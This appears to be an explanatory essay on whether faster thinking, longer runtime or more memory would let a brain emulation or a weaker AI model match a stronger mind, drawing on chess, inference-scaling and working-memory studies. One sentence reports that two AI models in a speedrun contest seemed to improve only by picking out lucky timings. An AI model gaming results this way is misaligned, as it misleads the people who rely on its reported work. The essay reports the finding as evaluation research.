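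The under-eights at the 2024 world chess championships for children had an average rating of about 1600. When they spent 10 to 15 minutes on a move, they played far below that level, so another hour per move would probably not have turned them into masters, though ten years of games and study might have. Regan also found that during the pandemic, young players developed just as well through online chess and study, mostly at fast speeds, as they had through slow tournaments in person. How long they spent on each move seems to have mattered less than how much they played and studied.

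A fast emulation could therefore gain far more than the time-limit studies suggest, if it keeps learning. In chess, it could play millions of games against copies of itself and find out at once who had won. But in biology or economics, it would often have to wait for results from the outside world to learn whether an idea was right.

A sped-up emulation would also have to stay curious and flexible for much longer than any person has lived, and there is no direct evidence about whether a human mind can do that.

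### Fatigue, boredom and very long lives

Human attention declines within a single session. *Evidence for positive allosteric modulation of cognitive-enhancing effects of nicotine* reports a test of sustained attention in which people missed more targets and reacted more slowly as time went on. With nicotine, they missed fewer targets and reacted faster overall, but the decline did not change significantly.

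A faithful emulation would also get tired, but its rest would take very little outside time. At a thousand times human speed, eight hours of sleep would take 29 seconds and a month's holiday 43 minutes. Sleep would still occupy about a third of the emulation's subjective time, as it does for people, so the speed-up would lose some, but not most, of its value.

Rest may not cure boredom or burnout after several centuries of the same work, and it would not prevent habits of thought from becoming rigid. Engineers could leave biological ageing out of the emulated neurons, but someone who had used the same method successfully for three hundred years might still be reluctant to give it up.

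Vinge guessed that a mind running a million times faster than a human's would burn out within weeks. He also doubted that any mind of fixed capacity could live forever. After a few thousand years, he wrote, it would look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person. At a million times human speed, three thousand subjective years pass in about 26 hours, so the repetition would begin well before the burnout, though Vinge offered no evidence for either guess. His remedy was for the mind to grow, which would make it more than a faster version of the original. He wondered what sympathy the grown mind would have for the person it had once been.

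Sotala describes a simpler remedy proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman. Engineers would save a snapshot of the emulation when it is rested and motivated. When the running copy got tired, they would delete it and start a fresh one from the snapshot.

A fresh copy that replaces a tired emulation does not remember what the tired one learned. Suppose each copy works for eight hours and leaves notes for its successor. If the notes take an hour to read, seven hours remain for new work, but once they take eight hours, no time remains. This method suits short tasks that need little background, such as checking one step of a proof, but it would not let an emulation spend years mastering a difficult field.

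Longer shifts avoid most of this problem. An emulation could work for a 40-year career and then hand over to a copy of its younger self, which would spend its first ten years studying what its predecessor had written. At a thousand times human speed, each career would last about 15 days. Human science already works roughly like this, with each generation learning from the books of the last, and it has not got stuck repeating the same work. The drawbacks are that a quarter of the time would go to education and that no single copy would know more than it could learn in one career.

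Shulman's other suggestion was to edit out the effects of fatigue and boredom on the brain. Results with existing drugs suggest that this is possible. In the attention test, galantamine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, reduced the decline in how many targets people detected over the session. Removing boredom would be riskier, because it helps make people abandon hopeless approaches. An emulation that never got bored might spend a thousand years on a dead end. Sotala also warns that a mind that changes its own motives may become worse at pursuing its original goals.

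### Waiting for the outside world

A fresh and motivated emulation would still have to wait for experiments. Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to programs. Suppose a project takes a human researcher ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. Faster thinking shortens only the nine years, so the project would still take at least one year.

| Speed-up factor | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | The whole project is faster by |
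|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 years | 1 year | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 33 days | 1 year | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 | 3.3 days | 1 year | 9.9 times |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 1 year | just under 10 times |

However fast the emulation thinks, it cannot finish the project in less than a tenth of the original time. A fivefold speed-up, which existing chips might achieve, saves more than seven years. Increasing the speed-up from a thousandfold to a millionfold saves about three days. To finish the project 100,000 times faster, the emulation would have to complete it, including all the experiments, in 53 minutes.

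The share of research time spent waiting varies greatly between fields. A mathematician can work for years without an experiment, so an emulation doing mathematics would get nearly the full benefit of its speed. But a trial of whether a drug keeps patients healthy for five years takes at least five years, however fast the researchers think.

The calculation also assumes that the emulation does the same experiments as the human researcher. Sotala notes a similar objection to Amdahl's law in computing, where people with more processors usually take on larger problems instead of repeating the old ones faster. An emulation running a thousand times faster would have a thousand subjective years to think during the year of experiments. It could study each result as it arrived and choose the next test more carefully. If this halved the experiments needed, the project would take six months, and the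 maximum speed-up would rise from ten to twenty. Nobody knows how many experiments better planning could eliminate, but some would still be needed wherever existing data did not contain the answer.

The same limit applies to an emulation that tries to speed itself up. Sotala describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation sooner. Suppose each generation is twice as fast as the last and takes two subjective years to design. The first design takes two years of outside time, the second one year, and the third six months, so the total never reaches four years. But if each generation also takes a year to build, ten generations take about fourteen years, even though the tenth takes only a day and a half to design.

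## Can extra running time make a weaker AI model equal a stronger one?

Researchers can give a trained AI model more time to compute before it answers, without changing the model, and compare its results with those of a better-trained model given less time. This is close to running a person at a thousand times the usual speed to see whether they catch up with someone more able, which nobody can do.

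Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), extra inference compute can let a smaller model beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems, depending on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

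### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can use extra inference compute in two ways. It can work longer on a single attempt, which gives it room to find and correct its mistakes, or it can make many attempts from scratch, of which only one needs to succeed.

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of success and 500 give more than 99 percent. No number of attempts helps if *p* is zero. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts is called pass@*k*.

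Starting again after each failed attempt is inefficient when a problem has many steps. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the example of a ten-step problem in which a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. The model would solve the whole problem only once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it could check each step and repeat only the ones it got wrong, it would need about 20 tries at individual steps. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki describes a real seven-step problem written for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. Only one of eleven attempts gave the right answer, although together the attempts had found most of the steps.

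McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two methods in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models a fixed number of tokens, either for one long attempt or for ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, splitting the budget raised the average pass rate from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 63 to 65 percent, and three of the newer models did worse. A fast emulation would be more like the single long attempt, because it would remember the steps it had already found.

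### The exchange rate in a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much thinking time it takes to replace a given amount of training. Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs learned through AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network starts with random moves and improves by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, so a larger search is equivalent to more thinking time.

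Jones trained about 200 networks, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages, and tested some of these on a nine-by-nine board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about 15 times less compute per move. Jones had expected playing to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily.

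Suppose two programs run on identical hardware, and one has had ten times as much training as the other. If the better-trained program takes one second per move, the other needs about 15 seconds to play as well, or one second on a computer 15 times as fast. Making up for a hundredfold gap in training takes 15 × 15, or 225, times as long, and a thousandfold gap takes 3,375 times as long. In general, a training gap of *g* requires about *g*<sup>1.18</sup> times as much thinking. The extra training is done only once, but the extra thinking is needed on every move.

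Jones also found that ten times the training added about 500 Elo points. If 15 times the search adds as many, each doubling of search adds about 128 points, within the range of 93 to 144 that human chess players gain when their time doubles.

If this exchange rate always held, enough time would close any gap, but the experiment covers only a limited range. The largest search was 512 times the smallest, enough to offset about a 200-fold gap in training. Each program's rating also followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so the gains eventually shrank. Jones's best programs played Hex perfectly on a small board, which left them no room to improve, so weaker programs could catch up.

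### How many problems come within reach

FrontierMath leaves more room for improvement. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the benchmark's 290 main problems 32 times, allowing up to a million tokens per attempt. Epoch also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
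| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not tested |

The first doubling of attempts raised the share of problems GPT-5 solved by more than five percentage points, and the last raised it by only 1.5. Epoch AI estimated that the share would stay below 50 percent however many more attempts the model had, though it could not rule out a very slow rise. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

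Other models of the time solved few of the problems that GPT-5 left unsolved. Epoch AI's runs of all models had together solved 57 percent of the problems, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the same tiers of the benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it seems that better training achieves what repeated attempts cannot, because Claude Fable 5 took a second version of FrontierMath, for which Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, so the answer key may have been wrong for some of the problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times. GPT-5's score probably did level off, since its gains shrank with nearly every doubling, but the true ceiling may have been higher than 50 percent.

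### An older model with more time

McFadyen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving older and newer models the same problems and the same token budgets. They tested three generations from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). On twelve FrontierMath problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the rest.

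McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder problems, which older ones did not solve reliably within the token limits tested. This difference was more consistent than any saving in tokens. Newer models used fewer tokens on coding and cybersecurity tasks, but showed no significant saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. They also succeeded more often on problems that they could solve at all. Older models may therefore not be able to match newer ones just by using more tokens. Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability, but they help much less with problems that a model almost never solves.

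On some tasks, a weaker model given extra time can outperform a stronger one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cybersecurity skill by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model completed tasks of about 40 minutes, and the best models completed tasks of roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, the weaker model reached about four hours, which beat the best models on the smaller budget, though they reached about 14 hours on the larger one.

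If the weaker model's task length grew at a steady rate between those two budgets, it would have needed about six times the tokens to reach two hours and draw level. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, so after about a year, the weaker model could reach two hours for what its original budget cost. But the stronger models would get cheaper too, and they gained more from the extra tokens. The weaker model would need about 400 million tokens to reach 14 hours if it kept improving at the same rate. It might not, because AISI found in earlier tests that older models gained less than newer ones from large budgets.

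Some of these gains do not show time making up for ability, because longer tasks need more tokens however capable the model is. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending more on a larger task, at the same fraction of the human cost, should not count as buying extra performance. A model that ran out of tokens halfway through may have been able to finish the task with more. Redwood Research also says that each model's returns level off at some task length, and that more capable models level off at longer tasks.

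The gap is wider in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, gave several models large budgets to improve on a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but only because they had picked out lucky timings. When METR retested them, their final programs were no faster than the starting point. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

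Some evidence does suggest that extra running time can close the gap. BestHub's *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI's Real Upper Limit?* describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-5.5 had a clear advantage over GPT-5.4 when both had the same number of tokens, but no advantage when both had the maximum budget. However, the two models are closely related, and the benchmark may have been too easy to show a difference between them at the maximum budget.

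A formula in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives one reason why the gains run out. It estimates a model's error as

*E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *G*/*k*<sup>γ</sup>

where *N* is the model's size, *D* is the amount of training data, *k* is the number of attempts, and researchers fit the other quantities to experiments. More attempts shrink only the last term. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts for the same money. But even with unlimited attempts, the errors that come from its small size and limited training remain.

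Whether a weaker model catches up can also depend on how performance is scored. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that if a score has an upper limit, the gap between a model with fast-growing training compute and one with slower-growing compute eventually shrinks to nothing, because both approach the limit. If the score instead rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap keeps widening. Two models that score almost the same on individual steps can differ greatly in how often they complete a long job. On a job with 500 steps, where any mistake is fatal, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, while one that gets 99.9 percent right succeeds about 61 percent of the time.

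### Does training add ability or only save attempts?

Extra attempts sometimes replace training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful responses more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this second stage teaches a model to solve new problems.

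In one study, base models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, solved fewer problems on a single attempt than versions that had received further training. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook the trained versions on every maths benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

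A model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had reached the correct answer to 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The trained model's solutions were also ones the base model was likely to write. Reinforcement learning seemed to make good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds, and it made some rare solutions disappear.

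A model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a method called distillation, solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested. In these experiments, extra attempts could replace the reinforcement learning but not the distillation.

The conclusion about reinforcement learning may not hold for other training methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which presents training problems in a planned order, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would do so, and their models were small by current standards. Reinforcement learning can create new ability in games. Jones's Hex programs began with random moves and learned to play perfectly without a teacher, while random play would not have produced perfect play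 in any realistic number of games.

Yue and colleagues' finding is interesting because the base models needed only hundreds of attempts, which is a realistic number. They point out that a program choosing words at random would also find every correct solution eventually. Such a program would match any model in principle, but not within any practical time or budget.

### Recognising the right answer

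All the pass@*k* figures are based on the assumption that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Epoch AI could do this with an answer key, but a mathematician working on an unsolved problem would have to judge GPT-5's 32 attempts without one.

Making a very large number of attempts is useful when the results are easy to check, as when a programmer can run a program against tests or software can verify a formal proof. But each further gain takes many more attempts. In a note on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) cites results for AlphaCode, an older system that wrote programs for coding contests. AlphaCode solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15 percent with a thousand attempts, and over 30 percent with a million.

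Without a checker, a common method is voting, which means taking the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer on 10 percent of attempts, one particular wrong answer on 30 percent, and various other wrong answers on the rest. With a checker, 22 attempts give it a 90 percent chance of success, but with voting, more attempts make the most common wrong answer more likely to win. METR quotes a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that voting and automatic scoring of answers both stop improving after several hundred attempts.

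McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps models to know whether an answer is right by letting them submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Later answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when models learned after each submission whether it was correct, but by only nine points when they didn't. Even the nine-point figure overstates the gain, because any correct submission counted, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Some of the 25 points may come from ruling out guesses, which a person with an answer checker could also do.

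On a set of difficult medical conversations, all six models plateaued within 16,000 tokens, and budgets hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra compute helps little when a model gets weak feedback or none. The same would probably be true of an emulation. It could test a million variations of a computer program, but it would need good judgement to choose among a million theories of history.

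### Minds that learn as they work

Most of the tested models do not learn from their attempts. Each new attempt starts with the same network, as if someone asked a person the same question a hundred times and erased their memory after each answer. During a long attempt, the model can read what it has already written, up to a limit. McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier text with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. An emulation with working plasticity would keep what it learned, so a model that stops improving after 32 attempts is a poor guide to when an emulation would stop.

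People seem to make better use of long projects than models have so far. METR notes that on several research tasks, AI agents outperformed humans on small budgets and fell behind on large ones. In the NanoGPT contest, even the best agents were better value than people only up to about $3,000 of spending. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 percent of improvement. The effort behind each successful contribution stayed fairly stable from January 2025 onwards, even though people had presumably made the easiest improvements first. These estimates are rough because METR based them on two interviews and a language model's guesses. The many contributors also built on each other's work, and one person working alone for centuries might run out of ideas sooner.

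An emulation far ahead of everyone else would have no stronger teacher, so it would have to learn from its own successes and failures. This worked for Jones's Hex programs because every game ended in a clear win or loss. The language models that Yue and colleagues tested also had clear feedback, yet they mostly got better at what they could already do.

Training a model on more data reduces one term in the formula for its error, but doesn't change the term that depends on the model's size. Nobody has measured a similar relationship for brains. If one exists, an emulation with a fixed number of neurons and synapses would eventually stop gaining from more study, and would need a larger brain to improve further.

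## What would more memory add?

An emulation that studied for a thousand years would forget much of what it learned, as people do. The simplest remedy is to give it files it can write to and search. Engineers could also try to increase how much it remembers without looking anything up, or how many things it can think about at once. These changes would help with different problems, and some would be much harder to make than others.

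### Notes and instant lookup

People already gain a great deal from notes. With a pencil, most adults can multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which almost nobody can do in their head. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes keeping AI systems at a human level for safety, and advises against giving one more than 10 gigabytes of storage. That is roughly enough for the text of Wikipedia, and the paper argues that direct access to so much knowledge would make the system "qualitatively superintelligent". But anyone with a smartphone has had access to the same text for years without becoming superintelligent. If an AI did much more with that text, the reason would be how it used it.

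People can look something up only if they know what to look for. In 1978, the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a number in a well-known formula from number theory, is one more than 196,883, which comes from the study of a huge symmetrical structure called the Monster. Mathematicians had not expected the two subjects to be related, but the near-match turned out to be the first sign of a deep connection. Specialists could have looked up either number, but even with a faster search, they had no reason to compare the two unless they remembered one while reading about the other.

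What comes to mind depends on what a person has learned and what they think they are looking at. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes an experiment with go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones. In go, players try to surround the opponent's stones, while in gomoku they try to get five in a row. People who had been taught both games were asked to recall a go position and a gomoku position, which were the same position rotated and with the colours swapped. They recalled the stones that mattered in the game they had in mind almost twice as well as those that mattered in the other. They picked out the relevant stones using what they knew of the game, without deliberately searching for them.

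Engineers could imitate this with a program that follows what the emulation is reading and suggests related facts, but the emulation would still have to consider each suggestion. If a page takes two minutes to read and the program offers 20 suggestions that each take five seconds to consider, the page would take almost four minutes. A program that made only good suggestions would save that time, but it would need an expert's judgement of what is relevant, so it would be doing part of the emulation's thinking.

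### Long-term memory

For knowledge to come to mind unprompted, the emulation has to learn it. Estimates of how much a brain can store differ by a factor of 100,000. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Alan Turing, who in 1950 gave a range of 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits and favoured the lower end. Their own estimate is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, near the top of Turing's range, based on 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each and one bit per synapse. This is rough, because some synapses may store several bits and synapses do not all work independently.

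People seem to fill this space slowly. Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* mentions Rajveer Meena, a memory expert who completed a test of 1,125 random digits in an hour. A random digit contains about 3.3 bits of information, so he took in roughly one bit per second. Random digits may be a poor measure, since a memory of a face or a street could contain far more information, so the table also shows a rate a hundred times higher. Both columns assume 16 hours of learning a day and no forgetting.

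| Storage capacity | Time to fill at 1 bit per second | Time to fill at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>10</sup> bits | 480 years | 5 years |
| 10<sup>12</sup> bits | 48,000 years | 480 years |
| 10<sup>15</sup> bits | 48 million years | 480,000 years |

The five-year figure can't be right, because people go on learning for decades. Based on the rest of the table, a few centuries of study might fill a human memory or use less than a thousandth of it. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through 480 years in under six months, so it could reach such a limit quickly if there is one.

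Nobody has reached the brain's storage limit so far. The record for memorising digits of pi rose from 511 in 1973 to 10,000 in 1978 and 70,000 in 2015. Even 70,000 digits contain only about 230,000 bits, a tiny fraction of Turing's lowest estimate of the brain's capacity. But every record holder has had less than a century to learn, so these records are weak evidence about what would happen in an emulation's fifth century of study.

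In a nearly full brain, new learning would probably weaken old knowledge rather than stop suddenly, because many memories share the same synapses. The emulation could look up what it had lost, but that knowledge would no longer come to mind unprompted.

Without working plasticity, an emulation could not build this kind of memory. It could keep notes, but it would read each one as if for the first time, and it would not improve with practice.

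### Working memory and reasoning

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind for a short time. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that the real limit is three to five, averaging about four. People often seem to remember more because they combine items into chunks. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly linked to each other and much more weakly linked to whatever else is in mind. For example, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters FBICBSIBMIRS can remember four chunks instead of twelve separate letters. When researchers prevent chunking, for example by making people repeat a word aloud while they study a list, people recall only about four items.

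People who can hold more in mind also tend to reason better. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. An analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence. Two other analyses, which combined several tests of each ability to reduce measurement error, found correlations of 0.72 and 0.85. A correlation of 0.72 means the two abilities share about half their variation. Some of the overlap may come from the tests, because several studies used arithmetic to measure both abilities.

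Hagemann and colleagues tested whether working memory affects reasoning by having 60 people solve problems from Raven's matrices while doing a second task. Scores fell when the second task occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. This interference explained 15 percent of the variation in reasoning scores, compared with 40 percent of the variation in scores on direct tests of working memory. Working memory therefore seems to affect reasoning, but other abilities must matter too. The experiment also only reduced capacity, so it doesn't show whether adding capacity would help. Someone may need to hold four items in mind to solve these problems but gain nothing from being able to hold forty.

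Extra time can sometimes make up for less available working memory. In an early experiment by the psychologist Alan Baddeley and his colleagues, people judged whether statements such as "A is not preceded by B" matched a pair of letters, while repeating words or digits aloud. They took longer to judge when the material they repeated was more complex. But these problems were very simple, and a harder one might become impossible rather than just take longer.

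If working memory limits reasoning, training it should help people reason. The first study to test this with a demanding memory exercise found an improvement, but later studies with better controls did not. In one, people got 44 percent better at the exercise over 20 days but improved no more than the control groups on Raven's matrices or a different working-memory test. *Near and far transfer in cognitive training*, which pooled earlier meta-analyses of many kinds of mental training, found no effect on unrelated abilities after allowing for placebo effects and publication bias.

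Training probably does not enlarge working memory, so these results leave open whether a larger one would be useful. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* describes a trial in which one group did eight weeks of memory exercises that adapted to their ability, while a control group did exercises that did not adapt. Brain scans showed no difference between the groups in structure or function. No one has a working memory with room for twenty items, so nobody has measured how well such a person would reason.

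### The student who recalled 82 digits

Practice can still produce impressive feats of memory. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes how Steve Faloon, a co-author and an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours. In each session, a researcher read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next list was longer if he was right and shorter if he was wrong.

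Faloon began with an average span of seven digits. After four sessions, he said he had reached his limit at eight or nine. In the fifth, he recalled eleven. His span kept rising for two years, reaching 79 digits by the time of the 1980 paper and eventually 82.

He was a keen long-distance runner and had started turning the digits into running times, such as 3492 into 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Digits that made no sense as a time became dates or ages, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6. To keep the times in order, he decided before each list how to divide it. He put three or four digits in each group, combined a few groups into a larger one, and later added another level above that.

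This last step was essential. Chase and Ericsson also trained a woman who turned digits into dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965. She improved as quickly as Faloon at first, but she tried to hold all her dates in mind at once instead of arranging them in levels. She never got beyond about 18 digits, or four dates.

Several findings suggest that Faloon's working memory never grew. His groups almost always contained three or four digits, even after two years. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last few digits, so the rest must already have been in long-term memory. His span for digits rose more than tenfold, but his span for letters did not increase. Chase and Ericsson concluded that people can reliably hold only three or four items in mind, however much they practise. Faloon had used his knowledge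 of running to put more information into each item.

Chess masters can recall almost a whole board after seeing it for five or ten seconds, while novices remember three or four pieces. When the pieces are placed randomly, both groups do badly. In another study, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a working program but only six of a scrambled one.

The skill does not spread to other material because the knowledge behind it does not apply there. Running times don't help anyone remember letters, and most of a chess master's patterns are useless on a random board. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) found that even ordinary practice has narrow effects. People who practised remembering digits on a screen improved by 18 percent over 20 sessions, but showed no clear improvement with letters or spoken digits. With only 20 people in each training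 group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

A fast emulation could acquire many such skills. At a thousand times human speed, 230 hours of practice takes 14 minutes, and ten years of chess takes less than four days. It would have to learn each subject separately, but it would have time to, provided its long-term memory did not fill up. In familiar subjects, it could then work as though its working memory were much larger. It would not have this advantage in a subject that nobody understood yet, because it would first have to discover which patterns were worth learning.

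### A long proof in small pieces

Some ideas may be too large for human working memory. If a theory had thirty parts that made sense only together, a person who can hold four in mind at once might never grasp it, even with unlimited time. The usual reply is that people break large ideas into smaller ones and name them. Students of calculus spend weeks learning what a derivative is, and afterwards the word "derivative" takes up one place in working memory.

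Suppose a mathematical proof has 1,024 steps and a reader can hold four things in mind. The reader can combine every four steps into a lemma (a smaller result with its own proof), which gives 256 lemmas. Every four lemmas can then be combined into a larger result, and so on, until a single statement stands for the whole proof after five levels. The reader never has to hold more than four things in mind at once. A proof about a thousand times longer, with a million steps, would need only ten levels.

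But the reader now sees few of the steps side by side. Only 1,536 of the proof's 523,776 pairs of steps, or 0.3 percent, belong to the same lemma. If steps 12 and 900 rely on conflicting assumptions that the lemmas do not state, the reader could accept every part and miss the contradiction. A mind that held 32 items would need only two levels, but it would still see only 3 percent of the pairs together.

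Faloon's recall shows that moving from one chunk to another can be hard. When researchers read him a group of digits from a list and asked for the group before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds on average if the two groups belonged to the same larger group, and 10.1 seconds if they did not.

Speed can make up for some of this, since an emulation could check the steps against each other in every combination. The table shows how long that would take at ten seconds per combination, without breaks.

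| Steps compared at once | Combinations | Time at human speed | Time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 524,000 | 61 days | 87 minutes |
| 3 | 178 million | 57 years | 21 days |
| 4 | 46 billion | 14,400 years | 14 years |
| 5 | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 million years | 2,900 years |

These times are far longer than usually necessary, because a mathematician would not search blindly and most proofs have few important connections between distant steps. But the times grow very quickly. A mind with room for five items might notice a pattern among five steps directly, while an emulation with room for four would have to summarise some of the steps first and might leave out the detail that matters.

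Mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for anyone to hold in mind. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but one large case had a serious gap that they did not fill until 2004. A larger working memory might not have prevented this, because ten thousand pages would still have been too much to hold in mind. An emulation with time to read every page carefully would have had a good chance of finding the gap.

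### Why storage is easier to add

Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe a simple model of human memory, adapted from the computer scientist Manuel Blum. The model has a long tape for long-term memory and a very short tape that holds two or three pointers to places on the long one. Writing to the long tape is slow, but reading from it is fast once a pointer gives the right place. Extra storage lengthens the long tape but doesn't add pointers.

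Storing files is also cheap. At 2017 prices, hard drives that hold 10<sup>15</sup> bits cost about $6,000. (Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the cost at $50,000, but they seem to have counted bits as bytes.) Expanding an emulation's own long-term memory would be harder, because it might require more synapses, which would have to fit in the fast, expensive memory of the chips that run the emulation.

*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that many current theories treat working memory as the part of long-term memory that is active at a given moment, with attention limiting how much can be active. If these theories are right, engineers would have to alter the circuits that control attention to enlarge working memory, because there would be no separate store to expand.

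The new circuits would also have to keep the extra items apart. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list. They remembered which words they had seen but not where each belonged. An emulation with room for twenty items would gain little if it kept mixing them up.

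Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware could give a digital mind something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more trains of thought at once. This might be fairly easy in an AI designed to use the extra hardware. In an emulation, more chips would only run the same neurons faster unless engineers also changed the simulated brain.

Greater speed would probably not enlarge working memory either. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) examines an old hypothesis that people can keep in mind only as many items as they can mentally run through in a short, fixed time. If so, a faster emulation would hold no more items, because it would also forget them faster. To double the limit, engineers would have to make the emulation run through the items twice as fast without forgetting them any sooner.

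## Could a superintelligence understand something a fast human never could?

An argument from computer science suggests that an emulation with endless time and perfect notes could eventually take in any idea. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough patience can carry out any calculation that a computer can. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could carry out everything it does in the same way.

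### The argument from universal computation

In 1936, Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a table of simple rules. He showed that one such machine, a universal Turing machine, can simulate any other if its tape holds a description of the other machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can.

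Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a post to a mailing list, applied this to superintelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a finite superintelligence does, a Turing machine could also do.
2. Any person of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience.
3. So a person could carry out every step that the superintelligence does, if they had the right program.
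4. If the person ran fast enough, they would finish as soon as the superintelligence, and would therefore be a superintelligence too.

Bostrom assumed that the physicist Roger Penrose is wrong to think that brains do something no computer can. He also ignored whether the universe has enough matter to make the paper. The superintelligence has to be finite because no Turing machine can run an uncomputable ideal such as AIXI.

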